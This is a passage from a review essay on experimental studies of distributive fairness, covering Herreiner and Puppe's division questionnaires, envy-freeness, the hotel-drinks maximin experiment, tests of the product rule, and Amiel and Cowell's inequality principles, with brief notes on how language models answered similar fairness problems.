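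*Inequality Aversion and Efficiency with Ordinal and Cardinal Social Preferences* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2009), a paper on bargaining, gives a two-step rule meant to capture this behaviour. The first step is to find the most equal division as a reference point. If no Pareto improvement on it is possible, that division is the answer. Otherwise, the second step is to move to a division that makes everyone better off, as long as this does not create "too much" inequality. Herreiner and Puppe leave the limit open and expect it to vary from person to person. Their bargainers had to hand out all the goods, so nobody could make the outcome equal by destroying everything. For the questionnaire, the first step needs the earlier qualification about waste.

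The rule fits the students' choices well in Problem 4. The reference gives each person 31, and most students chose the small improvement over it. Slightly more than 10% also gave someone the spare good, which widens the gap to 7 or 8. In Problem 5 the reference gives each person 45, and 58.3% of the students chose one of the two listed divisions that are better for everyone.

Problem 1 is harder to explain this way. If the reference is 49 and 48, most students refused to move from it to a division with a gap of 4, the same gap that half of them accepted in Problem 5. At least 29 students must have done both, because even if every law student threw C away in Problem 1, at least 137 of the 216 economics students did so too, and 108 of those 216 chose 52, 48 and 51 in Problem 5. For these students, "too much" was not a fixed number. They may have weighed the gap against what people gained from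 the move, since the move in Problem 5 gives all three people between 3 and 7 units more, while the move in Problem 1 helps only person 2.

The rule does worst in Problem 2, where it fits at most 39% of the answers, including those of students who stayed at 45 each. A quarter of the students stayed there, and 12.7% moved to 47, 45 and 52, which leaves nobody worse off. But another 26.2% chose 47, 48 and 43, which gives person 3 less than the reference division does. The rule forbids this no matter how much inequality a person will tolerate.

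Problems 6 and 8 give better evidence that the students were balancing equality against gains for everyone. In Problem 6, they could choose between 45 each and a division worth 48, 60 and 52. The second division is better for everyone but leaves a gap of 12 between the largest and smallest shares, and slightly more students chose equality (32.6% against 28.1%). Problem 8 had the same values with two of the goods relabelled, plus 7 units of money to hand out. This time 32.2% chose the more generous division of the goods and only 22.5% chose the equal one. Almost everyone who chose the generous division used the money to narrow the gap. Among those who chose the equal one, more than half either gave everyone 2 units and threw the last unit away, or gave out no money.

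### One favourite each

The students' explanations suggest a different way of reaching these divisions. Herreiner and Puppe found that the students mostly justified their choices by describing a procedure, which was nearly always to give each person the good that he or she values most. Explanations that were not mainly about a procedure were usually about equality. Herreiner and Puppe summarise the explanations without counting them, so it is unclear how many students gave each kind.

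The procedure can lead to very different results from giving each good to the person who values it most, although the two sound alike. In Problem 2, giving each good to whoever values it most produces 47, 93 and 20. This allocation has the largest total, but only 9% chose it.

| Problem 2 | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 47 | 45 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 45 | 5 | 48 | 2 |
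| Person 3 | 23 | 25 | 32 | 20 |

Under the students' procedure, person 1 gets B. Persons 2 and 3 both want C most, so the procedure needs a tie-break. If C goes to person 2, who values it more, and person 3 gets what is left, the result is the popular division that the two-step rule forbids, with payoffs of 47, 48 and 43.

The procedure also leads to the most popular answers in the other three problems. In Problem 1, the favourites are A and B, and C is left over. In Problem 4, each person has a different favourite, which gives 32, 33 and 32 with one good left over. In Problem 5, the first round gives 32, 26 and 30, and 6.9% of the students stopped there and threw three goods away. Giving each person their favourite of the remaining three goods raises the totals to 52, 48 and 51, which half the students chose.

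Someone who threw C away in Problem 1 may have been avoiding inequality, or may have given each person a favourite and seen no fair way to hand out the leftover. Problem 6 helps to separate these explanations. Giving each person their favourite good in that problem produces values of 48, 40 and 52. The remaining good is worth 20 to person 2, who has the least, and giving it to him changes the values to 48, 60 and 52. The gap between the best-off and worst-off people is 12 either way, so throwing the good away hurts the worst-off person and lowers the total without making the gap smaller. The 18.4% of students who threw it away probably wanted each person to get only their favourite good.

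The reported procedure probably shaped these students' choices. It is the kind of explicit rule that researchers can easily miss if they only test properties of the final payoffs. But it is incomplete, because it needs a way to break ties and deal with leftovers, and students who used it must have handled leftovers differently in Problems 1 and 5. It also cannot explain the most popular answer to Problem 6, 45 each, which gives nobody their favourite good. Different students may have used different rules, or the same students may have switched between rules. We cannot tell which from the published percentages, but each student answered enough problems that someone could check using the individual answers.

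Training changed how students explained their choices more than it changed the choices. Those in the justice course used economists' terms, sometimes incorrectly, while the others rarely mentioned efficiency or envy. But the justice students' choices differed significantly from everyone else's in only one problem. The law students, who had no such training, differed more from the economists. In Problem 2, for example, among those who chose one of the two most popular divisions, 68% of the law students and 46% of the economists preferred 47, 48 and 43 to exact equality. A researcher who had only the explanations might therefore have misjudged which groups chose differently.

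The format of the questionnaire may have encouraged the students to follow procedures. They had to build a division out of separate goods, while Yaari and Bar-Hillel's applicants picked one from a list. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that this difference matters for some language models. They gave Herreiner and Puppe's problems to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When these two had to produce a division, they rarely minimised inequality unless the division was also attractive in some other way, but when they chose from a menu, they consistently preferred equal payoffs. It would be worth running the same comparison with people, since these results are not evidence about them.

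### Avoiding envy without mentioning it

Problem 3 comes closest to a direct test for a tacit rule. Only the 216 economics students answered it.

| Problem 3 | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D | Good E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 40 | 2 | 3 | 25 | 30 |
| Person 2 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 26 | 26 |
| Person 3 | 10 | 26 | 26 | 12 | 26 |

The two most popular divisions both give A to person 1 and produce payoffs of 40, 52 and 52. In the first, person 2 gets B and D and person 3 gets C and E. In the second, person 2 gets D and E and person 3 gets B and C. A rule based only on payoffs must treat the two alike. But D and E together are worth 55 to person 1, so in the second division she would prefer person 2's share to her own. In the first, the others' shares are worth 27 and 33 to her, and nobody envies anyone. The students chose this envy-free division more than twice as often as the second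 (27.8% versus 12.5%).

According to an earlier paper on the same data, *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2004), 60 students chose the envy-free division and 27 the other. Only five of the 60 explained their choice by envy-freeness, even though Herreiner and Puppe counted anyone who used the reasoning, with or without the term. Four of the five were taking the justice course. Without those five, students still favored the envy-free division by 55 to 27, which is very unlikely to be chance. Herreiner and Puppe conclude that envy-freeness matters whether or not people express it, and suggest that it may be too abstract to put into words easily.

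This is what we would expect if people had a tacit rule, but the order of the table could also explain it. Suppose a student works through the goods from left to right. A goes to person 1. B is worth the same to persons 2 and 3, so it goes to person 2, who comes first in the table. C goes to person 3 and D to person 2, because they value those goods most. Person 3 now has the least, so she gets E. The result is the envy-free division, although the student never compared one person's share with another's. Herreiner and Puppe mention that Herreiner found the same preference in several similar problems, which makes this explanation less likely, unless those tables favoured the envy-free division in the same way.

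The 2004 paper also suggests that people can learn envy-freeness, because the preference was stronger among students in the justice course (24 to 8) than among the others (36 to 19). This evidence is weak, because the 2007 paper reports a p-value of 0.35 for the comparison, so a difference at least this large would be quite common if the two groups had the same preference.

If people have a tacit rule about envy, they readily set it aside. In Problem 7, the most popular allocation of the goods gave the three people 45, 40 and 45, with 5 units of money left to add. Person 3 envied person 1, whose good was worth 50 to her. A student could give the money to person 2, which would make everyone equal, or to person 3, which would remove the envy. Of the 267 students, 55% gave it to person 2. Another 19% gave person 3 more than person 1, and just four students favoured person 1. Few students therefore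 put removing envy ahead of equality, but far more favoured the person who envied than the person who was envied.

### When people bargain for themselves

Herreiner and Puppe also ran experiments in which people had to agree on a division and received money according to what they got. An advantage over the questionnaire is that the researchers kept the messages participants sent each other by computer while deciding. In the experiments behind the two-step rule, 192 people bargained in pairs over four goods. Each pair had ten minutes to agree, and if they failed, neither person got anything for that round.

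In one problem, pairs could choose a division worth 45 to each player or one worth 46 and 75. Both players would gain from the second option, but of the 43 pairs that reached an agreement, 22 chose 45 each and only 19 chose 46 and 75. The other two pairs chose 66 and 40, which has a slightly smaller gap than 46 and 75 but gives one player less than the equal division. Its unpopularity suggests that people do use the equal division as a reference, though Herreiner and Puppe point out that 66 and 40 also has a smaller total than 46 and 75.

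All 22 pairs that chose the equal division had mentioned it while bargaining, and four of them had also discussed the improvement and rejected it. Of the 19 pairs that chose the improvement, 13 had mentioned the equal division first. Six of those 13 said explicitly that both players would be better off than with the equal division. At least these six pairs put the comparison at the centre of the rule into words before their choice was final.

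The rule fits 92% of the agreements in which the players could see the payoffs, but simply choosing the smallest gap fits 82%. In six of the eight rounds, the most equal division could not be improved on, so the two rules led to the same division. In the problem just described, payoffs of 45 each and payoffs of 46 and 75 both fit the rule, because it does not specify how much inequality is too much. Bargaining also mixes fairness with self-interest, so a player who refuses 46 and 75 may think it unfair or may be holding out for a bigger share.

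Equality mattered less when the players could see how each of them ranked the bundles of goods but not the payoffs. In a similar problem with only rankings, just 2 of 24 pairs chose the division that gave both players bundles of the same rank, even though they could have done better with another division. Herreiner and Puppe think this is because a difference in rank might not mean a difference in money. How much people will give up for equality therefore seems to depend on how precisely they can see the inequality.

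Envy-freeness had only a small effect when people bargained. The 2007 revision of *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* compares six rounds in which pairs could choose between payoffs that differed by 1 and payoffs that differed by 17. In three of these rounds, the nearly equal division was also envy-free, and 66 pairs chose it while none chose the very unequal one. In the other three, the very unequal division was envy-free, but only 4 pairs chose it and 62 chose the nearly equal one. The difference between the two sets of rounds is statistically significant, but it consists of those four pairs. Herreiner and Puppe call envy-freeness a "secondary" criterion, which matters only when simpler criteria do not settle the question.

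Groups of three also bargained over goods and money, and their choices in one problem again suggest that people care about procedure. Two divisions each gave the three people payoffs of 45, 45 and 50, and neither caused envy. In one, the goods alone were worth 40, 45 and 50, and the money raised the lowest payoff. In the other, the goods gave everyone 45, and the money then put one person ahead. Eleven groups chose the first division and four the second. With so few groups this could be chance, but it would make sense if people hand out the goods first and then use the money to make up for any shortfall.

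### Is it acceptable, or would you rather swap?

In most of Herreiner and Puppe's questionnaire, the students judged what other people should get. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, asked people about their own share. They paid 150 people a flat dollar each through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant imagined being one of four pirates who had found ten items of treasure, and judged ten different ways of dividing treasure among the pirates.

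The researchers chose divisions that met various conditions from fair division theory. A division is proportional if each of the four pirates gets at least a quarter of the treasure, by that pirate's own valuation. Such a division may not exist when the items cannot be split, so theorists also use a relaxed version, in which each pirate would reach a quarter if they got one more item from someone else's share. Participants said their share was acceptable in 85% of cases when it was proportional and in 78% when it met only the relaxed version.

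This difference was not statistically significant, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the relaxed version may be good enough in practice. But each figure rests on about 60 answers, so the true difference could easily be 15 or 20 points, or zero. People accepted much smaller shares far less often than either of these. They seem to have had some minimum in mind, but the study does not show whether many of them put it at exactly a quarter.

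The researchers offered to let some participants swap their share for another pirate's, and counted a refusal as a judgement that the share was fair. By this measure, envy-free divisions did significantly better than proportional ones. There was no significant difference between the two when participants could see every pirate's share and were instead asked whether their own was acceptable.

The questions also gave different results for weaker conditions. One is a relaxed version of envy-freeness, which allows envy only if removing a single item from the envied share would end it. In theory, this guarantees more than the relaxed version of proportionality. But participants who saw all the shares and only their own valuations were less likely to call such shares acceptable. When the researchers offered a swap instead, they found no significant difference.

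A person can think a share is fair and still take a better one. When participants could gain by swapping at another pirate's apparent expense, they did so 85% of the time if they knew only their own valuations, and 72% of the time if they also knew the other pirates'. In an envy-free division nobody can gain by swapping, so even a selfish person would refuse, and the researchers would record the division as fair. The swap question therefore favours envy-freeness whether or not people care about it. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, reanalysed the same answers and found that people judged 73% of shares fair when asked if they were acceptable, but only 31% when offered a swap. The second figure may be so much lower because people swapped for a better share even when they thought their own was fair.

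Han and colleagues also gave the scenarios to language models. Most of the models almost always accepted envy-free divisions but accepted the relaxed versions much less often than people, who accepted them about half the time. The researchers conclude that the models are more rule-based than people. This may be true, but the human figures combine 150 people's answers. If one person insists on at least 25% of the treasure and another accepts anything from 20% up, both are following a strict rule, yet their combined acceptance rate for a 22% share is 50%.

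When the researchers invited comments at the end, some participants described how they had decided. One was satisfied "as long as I received more than 25% of the total", which is almost exactly the proportionality condition. Another relied partly on "my gut of what I thought would be best". Several looked for roughly equal shares, and others said their own share was acceptable but that this did not make the division fair to the whole crew. The participant with the 25% rule is the clearest example of someone who could state a general condition, and comparing the rule with that person's ten answers would show whether they followed it.

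## Inferring a rule from choices: the hotel drinks experiment

In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, to imagine managing a hotel and serving one drink to two guests. A table showed how much each guest enjoyed each of four drinks, and participants chose which one they would like to serve. Each participant made 20 choices and wrote a reason for each.

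The researchers wanted to learn what a helper with no stake in the outcome, such as a household robot, should do when the people it serves want different things. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) points out that if nobody has specified a rule for combining the ratings of two users who disagree, a language model that recommends one option to both is in effect choosing a rule.

Unlike the fruit, the drink is shared. A drink that one guest loves takes nothing away from the other.

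### Four drinks, four rules

In one of the tables, each of the four rules that Gates and colleagues compared picks a different drink.

| Drink | The guests' payoffs | Highest payoff | Total | Lowest payoff | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 5 and 8 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 0.237 |
| 3 | 4 and 11 | 11 | 15 | 4 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 12 and 2 | 12 | 14 | 2 | 0.122 |

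Maximin favors drink 2, and the largest total favors drink 3. Maximax, which looks only at the happiest guest, favors drink 4. Inequality aversion favors drink 1. The researchers measured it by multiplying the two guests' shares of the total, which for drink 1 gives 3/7 × 4/7, or about 0.245. The score reaches its maximum of 0.25 whenever the guests enjoy a drink equally, even if neither enjoys it much.

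This is a severe form of inequality aversion, since both guests would be happier with drink 2 than with drink 1. A milder form, which subtracts the gap between the guests from their total, selects drink 2, as maximin does. So people may still care about equality even if the equality score describes their choices badly.

Only four of the 20 tables separated the rules this clearly. In another four, all the drinks had the same total. With two guests and a fixed total, the most equal drink is also the best for the worse-off guest, so these tables can't distinguish maximin from inequality aversion. Four more tables held the lowest payoff constant, so all their drinks were equally good under maximin. The researchers generated the last eight at random. All the payoffs were positive, and no drink's total was above 16.

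### From choices to weights

Gates and colleagues first divided each measure by its highest value in the table, so that the best drink on any measure scores 1. Drink 2 then gets 1 for its lowest payoff, 0.97 for equality, 0.87 for its total and 0.67 for its highest payoff. Each person has four weights, one for each measure. Multiplying a drink's four values by the weights and adding the results gives its overall score, s. The probability that the person chooses drink k is

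P(k) = e^s(k) / (e^s(1) + e^s(2) + e^s(3) + e^s(4)).

The probability therefore rises exponentially with the score. This is a maximum-entropy model, a standard tool in inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods for inferring someone's goals from their actions. The researchers looked for the weights that made each person's 20 choices most probable. No weight could be negative, and the four had to sum to one. They took the measure with the largest weight as the best description of that person.

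The experiment had five versions, each with different participants. In the basic version, the participant was the manager. In three others, the manager was a robot, and in two of these the participants learned whether the guests were friends or strangers. The last version used Rawls's veil of ignorance, so participants chose while imagining that they were one of the two guests, without knowing which.

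| Version | People | Maximin | Largest total | Maximax | Inequality aversion | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 36 | 83% | 3% | 8% | 6% | 72.9% |
| Robot | 35 | 63% | 17% | 14% | 6% | 66.4% |
| Robot, guests are friends | 35 | 83% | 9% | 9% | 0% | 71.3% |
| Robot, guests are strangers | 34 | 71% | 6% | 18% | 6% | 64.6% |
| Veil of ignorance | 33 | 48% | 18% | 27% | 6% | 59.5% |

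Maximin comes first in every version. This is surprising because the payoffs here are enjoyment, and when Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked about tastes in their fruit questions, the largest total was more popular than maximin. Gates and colleagues suggest that people think differently when one person's gain is another's loss. They also suggest that Yaari and Bar-Hillel might have found more maximin choices if they had asked each person more questions. The second explanation is weaker, because more questions would show how consistent each person was but would not change how 122 people had answered the first one.

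The last column shows how well the weights predicted new cases. The researchers estimated weights from half the participants on half the tables, averaged them, and used the averages to predict what the other participants chose in the other tables. In the basic version, they were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So the pattern carries over to new numbers and new people, although more than a quarter of the choices did not fit it.

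The prediction uses other people's average weights, so it shows that the group had a common pattern but is weaker evidence about whether any one person had a rule. Gates and colleagues also made predictions from each person's own weights, but they fitted those weights to the same choices. This raised the figure only slightly in the basic version, to 75.4%, but from 59.5% to 78.2% behind the veil. In the three robot versions, the change ranged from a slight fall to a gain of about 9 points. People behind the veil were probably about as consistent as the others but disagreed more with one another.

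People's preferred measure seems to have differed behind the veil. Maximin best described 30 of 36 people in the basic version but 16 of 33 behind the veil, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The drinks people chose behind the veil were also no more equal than drinks picked at random. Gates and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the preferred measure was much the same in all five versions, because a test on the summed scores found no significant difference.

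### Someone with no rule still gets one

A participant who picked every drink at random would still be assigned a rule, because the four weights must sum to one and the largest determines the rule. So the 83% is the share of people whose choices maximin describes better than the three alternatives do, and some of them may not follow it closely. Hosseini and colleagues later wrote that people in this experiment consistently chose by maximin, which describes the group better than it describes each person in it.

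The weights don't measure how closely people follow a rule, either. Even with all the weight on maximin, the model gives drink 2 only a 33% chance of being chosen, and drinks 1, 3 and 4 about 22%, 27% and 18%. It can't represent someone who always follows maximin, because weights that sum to one keep the scores close together. If two people faced only tables like this one, and one always took drink 2 while the other took it 60% of the time and otherwise picked among the other three at random, both would get a maximin weight of 1. An extra parameter for how strongly the scores govern the choice would distinguish them. The paper's supplement helps by comparing each participant's choices with random ones on every measure.

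The measures also overlap, which makes it harder to tell which rule people are using. Drinks with a high lowest payoff also tend to be more equal, and drinks with a high total tend to have a high maximum. In the basic version, people's choices beat random ones by 19.7 standard errors on the lowest payoff, but also by 11.2 on the total and 10.9 on equality. The model is designed to separate these effects, and its results clearly favour maximin over the other three measures. But if a person's real rule is not on the list, the model will attribute their choices to whichever listed measure resembles it most.

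The range of payoffs also matters. Gates and colleagues chose difficult trade-offs, such as 4 and 8 against 5 and 5. They expect that more extreme options would change people's behaviour, and that someone who favours equality would switch to the largest total once enough was at stake. Yaari and Bar-Hillel saw something similar when equality required Jones to give up too much. The totals in the drinks experiment never exceeded 16, so nobody had to decide whether a slightly better drink for one guest was worth an enormous loss to the other.

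### Several drinks for the same guests

A rule about the worst-off should lead to different choices if the guests will have more than one drink. In a second experiment, 24 people chose two drinks in a row from each table and another 21 chose three. Both groups could see how many drinks were coming and could change their earlier choices.

In the example above, serving drink 2 twice gives the guests 10 and 16. Serving drink 3 and then drink 4 gives them 16 and 13, which is better for the worse-off guest. Yet drink 4 served alone is the worst of the four by maximin. Maximin best described 87% of people when the researchers treated each pair of drinks as a single choice, but 58% for the first drink and 46% for the second when they analysed the drinks separately. People seem to have kept track of what each guest had received.

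This is better evidence of a general concern than the single drinks provide, because someone who just liked the combination of 5 and 8 would probably have served that drink again. But the concern need not be maximin. Drinks 3 and 4 together also give the highest product of any pair, and nearly equal payoffs. Alternating between the guests' favourites leads to the same pair, because drink 4 is one guest's favourite and drink 3 is the other's. Gates and colleagues considered this explanation and report that the data did not support it.

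With three drinks, maximin still best described 71% of people, but the model predicted their exact combination only 10.9% of the time, against 5% by chance. The researchers suspected that the arithmetic was too hard, so in a third experiment they added up the payoffs for different combinations and showed 29 new people six of the resulting options at a time. The model then predicted 60.5% of choices, against 16.7% by chance. People chose much more predictably when they did not have to work out the totals, so if they were following a tacit rule, they still needed to see the numbers it applied to.

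### Adding or multiplying?

Gates and colleagues did not test the product rule, which selects the option with the highest product of payoffs. In the example, this rule selects drink 3, whose product is 44, over drink 2, whose product is 40. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the product with the total directly. Participants imagined that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size, and chose the "best compromise". The payoffs were days of waiting saved, minutes of travel saved, extra years of life, or dollars off the cost of a visit.

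One proposal might save the groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars, while another might save each of them 51. The first has the larger total (203 against 153), but the second has a far larger product (132,651 against 10,201). When the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers chose the product rule's proposal 54% of the time and the largest total 17% of the time. Others also saw charts that showed either the total as the area of bars or the product as the volume of a box. These participants followed the product rule in 67% to 76% of their answers, and they favoured it even when the chart showed only totals.

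Moore and colleagues conclude that people strongly prefer the product rule, but these scenarios can't separate it from an equal split. Every payoff was 1, 51 or 101. With three equal groups, the total and the product can rank two proposals in opposite orders only when one gives everyone 51 and the other gives two groups 101 and the third 1. So whenever the two rules disagreed, the product rule favored the equal split, as did maximin.

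Moore and colleagues also used scenarios with random payoffs from 1 to 101. People again preferred the product to the total, and they strongly preferred it to maximin where those two disagreed. These scenarios give better evidence for the product rule than those with payoffs of only 1, 51 and 101, where a proposal with a higher minimum always has a higher product. The researchers also tested a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the total. People favoured the product over this rule for most sizes of penalty, but at two moderate sizes the rules never disagreed, so people's choices could not show which they were using.

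The results also do not show how any individual decides. Each person judged only four scenarios, and only a fifth of those who took a preliminary test of chart reading passed it. When both rules favoured the same proposal, just 42% of people who saw no charts chose it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that the charts helped people to understand the problem. They do not suppose that participants multiply in their heads, and they leave open what people do instead. If the product rule describes these people at all, it is probably a tacit rule or a by-product of something simpler.

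The disagreement with Gates and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. The largest total, the product and maximin belong to one family of rules, in which a single number sets how much inequality matters. At 0 the rule is the total, at 1 it is the product, and as the number grows without limit the rule approaches maximin. At 2, the rule selects the option with the smallest sum of reciprocals. That sum is 1/5 + 1/8, or 0.325, for drink 2 and 1/4 + 1/11, or 0.341, for drink 3, so the rule selects drink 2, as maximin does. Someone who picks that drink may be giving the worse-off guest strong but limited priority, similar to the weighted priority Miller discusses. Gates and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could fit this family of rules to each person's choices.

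### "Fair", "balanced" and "safest"

Participants wrote 3,460 justifications in the first experiment alone. When they were not among the guests, they tended to use words such as "fair", "balanced" or "equal". These words do little to explain why someone would choose drink 2, since drink 1 would be better if equality were all that mattered. A person who calls 5 and 8 "equal" may mean that neither guest does badly, or may want equality but not if it makes both guests less happy. "Both of them get at least 5" would have been more informative because it refers to the lower payoff.

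Behind the veil, people wrote more about gifts and gambles. One thought that "one of us might as well be very happy", which sounds like maximax. Another wrote "I don't know what guest I am so I made the safest choice". This person may well have chosen the same drinks as someone who cared about fairness, and the model would then give both the same weights. But caution and fairness would lead to different choices if the cautious person learned which guest they were.

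Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, found the opposite effect on what people wrote. Their participants played a tree-harvesting game and chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off players or harvest as much as possible. People who chose behind a veil were more likely to favour the worst-off and to mention fairness unprompted. The results probably differ because the comparison groups did. Weidinger and colleagues compared the veil with a condition in which people knew their own position and could choose selfishly, so the veil made people more impartial. Gates and colleagues compared it with being an outsider who gains nothing either way, so the veil gave people a personal stake to gamble on.

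Gates and colleagues give only a qualitative impression of the justifications. They report no coding scheme or counts, and the supplementary results they describe are about people's choices. So readers can't tell from the paper how many people stated anything like maximin, or whether those who did were the ones who followed it.

Such answers can be coded. In *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (2020), two coders sorted 51 healthcare workers' written accounts of what fairness means in assigning shifts. They classed 25 as about equality, 11 as about need and 11 as about both. But their "equality" category would be too broad for the drinks experiment. Coders would have to record, without seeing which drink each person chose, whether that person mentioned the lower payoff, the gap, the total or the happier guest.

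### The case for watching what people do

Gates and colleagues rely on people's choices because people do not always act as they say they do. They call behaviour the "ground truth" about what people think is right. They used numbers partly because, in an earlier repeat of the fruit study, people who read verbal descriptions of the rules did not seem to understand which divisions the rules would produce.

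A person's twenty choices show things that a word like "fair" does not, such as how much total enjoyment they will give up to help the worse-off guest. But a choice is not always a considered judgement about what is right. The question was which drink people would like to serve, and a good host might avoid giving anyone a bad drink without thinking that justice requires it. People also make mistakes, and a model that treats every choice as correct cannot distinguish a mistake from an exception the person would defend. Gates and colleagues doubt that decision-makers should automatically copy people's intuitions.

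People might confabulate the reasons they give, but researchers can check how closely those reasons match their choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) examined this for choices about which home to rent and which film to watch. Each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed in nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which of three mental shortcuts they had used. The researchers compared these reports with the weights and methods that best fitted the choices.

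The average correlation between a person's reported and inferred weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Between 35% and 47% of people correctly reported their whole method, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and were paid for accuracy, described that participant's weights less accurately than the participant did. This suggests that participants were not just looking back at their own choices and guessing.

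Parents choosing between schools seem to have less insight, although the correlations in the two studies measure different things. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, the weights inferred from parents' choices had an average correlation of only 0.39 with their ratings of how important each feature was. Using parents' stated weights instead of the inferred ones would have changed 16% of their choices. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person knew which attributes mattered more to them. The school study tested, for each feature, whether the parents who rated it higher also gave it more weight than other parents did. A parent could know that distance matters more to them than class size and still use the rating scale differently from other parents.

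Neither study was about fairness, and people may find it harder to report the weights they use in choices about fairness. Morris and colleagues told participants before they chose to pay attention to how they were choosing, and every attribute they later asked about was visible during the choices. The drinks tables, by contrast, showed only how much each guest enjoyed each drink. To use maximin, a participant had to find the lower number for each drink and compare those numbers, and some may have done this without thinking of "the worse-off guest" as something to weigh. Asking participants afterwards how much weight they had given to the worse-off guest might suggest the rule to them.

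## The same principle asked in words, in numbers and in different frames

Someone with an explicit rule should accept it as a general statement and follow it in an example. Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, tested whether people do both, using principles that economists rely on to measure inequality. They questioned 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany who had some training in economics but had not studied how to measure inequality. The students first saw pairs of short income lists and said which list was more unequal. They then judged the same principles in words and could change their earlier answers. Amiel and Cowell (1999) used this kind of evidence in *Thinking about Inequality* to ask whether economists and the public mean the same thing by inequality.

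Jancewicz's *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined* presents the original questions and results alongside the results from 132 students in Warsaw who answered a Polish translation. She also interviewed ten of these students, nine of whom had given answers that seemed to conflict.

These questions are about inequality, so a student could call a list more unequal and still think it fairer. But the same student judged both a principle and a case that falls under it, which did not happen in any of the fruit, goods or drinks experiments.

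### Moving one unit from 7 to 4

According to the transfer principle, moving a little income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality. The students saw two lists of five incomes, with no currency given.

| List | Poorest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 13 |

If the middle person in A gives one unit to the second-poorest, the result is B. The total is still 35 and the giver still has more than the receiver, so the principle implies that B is more equal. B is also more equal by standard measures. For example, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income, falls from 0.343 to 0.331.

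In the original study, 35% of the students said that B was more equal, 42% said it was more unequal and 22% saw no difference. Yet 60% agreed with the principle when it was stated in words, so at least a quarter of the students must have accepted the principle but rejected an example of it.

It is less clear how many agreed both times. Jancewicz quotes 36% from the original study, but this can't be a share of all the students, since only 35% agreed in numbers. In Warsaw, 38% agreed in numbers, 55% in words and 23% in both. If the two answers were unrelated, about 21% would have agreed in both. So whether a student accepted the principle in words barely predicted how that student judged the lists.

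Most of the students in the original study whose answers differed did not want to change their answers about the lists. If they had been using the transfer principle as a rule and had made a mistake, they should have welcomed the chance to correct it. When Jancewicz pointed out the conflict to her interviewees, they reluctantly either gave up the principle or changed their answer about the lists. One still thought that moving money to poorer people "seems fair, except in the case here".

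Most interviewees had not noticed that B was the result of a transfer. Those who rejected B often said that the incomes in A rise in even steps, while B breaks the pattern and leaves the poorest person further from the others. B does leave the poorest person further below the next person (4 units instead of 3), but closer to the middle person (5 units instead of 6).

A more principled objection to the transfer principle is that it assumes bringing two people closer together makes the whole group more equal, as *Does the Gini index represent* (2024) points out. When the transfer is between people in the middle, the richest person contributes nothing, and in this example the poorest gains nothing either. A student could therefore reject B after careful thought.

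According to Jancewicz, the principle sounded right to many people in words because they imagined an obvious example of it, but someone poor giving to someone even poorer did not appeal to them. Their rule may have been closer to "taking from the rich and giving to the poor reduces inequality", which does not apply to A and B. If so, they had a rule they could state, and their mistake was to agree to a broader one that someone else had written.

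### Principles that survive the change of form

The students' answers matched better for some principles than for others. Under the replication principle, if everyone in a society of three people with incomes of 5, 8 and 10 gains a twin with the same income, inequality should stay the same. Under the merging principle (economists call it decomposability), if the same people join two societies of equal size and total income, the society that was more unequal before should still be more unequal.

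| Principle | Agreed in numbers, original | Agreed in words, original | Agreed in numbers, Warsaw | Agreed in words, Warsaw | Agreed in both, Warsaw | Expected in both if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 35% | 60% | 38% | 55% | 23% | 21% |
| Replication | 58% | 66% | 51% | 60% | 45% | 31% |
| Merging | 57% | 40% | About half | 27% | 16% | About 14% |

With replication, nearly everyone who accepted the example also accepted the principle. The students could evidently connect a statement with a list of numbers when the link was easy to see, as it is when every income appears twice. With merging, they agreed more often when the question was in numbers than when it was in words, perhaps because the statement was hard to follow. The form of the question therefore does not always shift answers in the same direction.

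The students also compared incomes of 5, 8 and 10 with the same incomes doubled (10, 16 and 20) and with 5 added to each (10, 13 and 15). People who think inequality depends on ratios should say that only doubling leaves it unchanged, while people who think it depends on differences should say that only adding 5 does. Five questions tested which view the students held, two in numbers and three in words. In Warsaw, just eight students answered all five according to ratios, and ten according to differences.

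Another 24% of the Warsaw students said that inequality stays the same whether you add the same amount to every income or multiply every income by the same number. Adding 999 to incomes of 1, 2 and 3 gives 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002, and multiplying them by 1,000 gives 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, so anyone who accepts both claims must call these two lists equally unequal. When Jancewicz asked interviewees who had answered this way to rank all three lists together, most put them at different levels of inequality. They may already have had a view that the separate questions failed to bring out, or they may have formed one when they saw the lists side by side.

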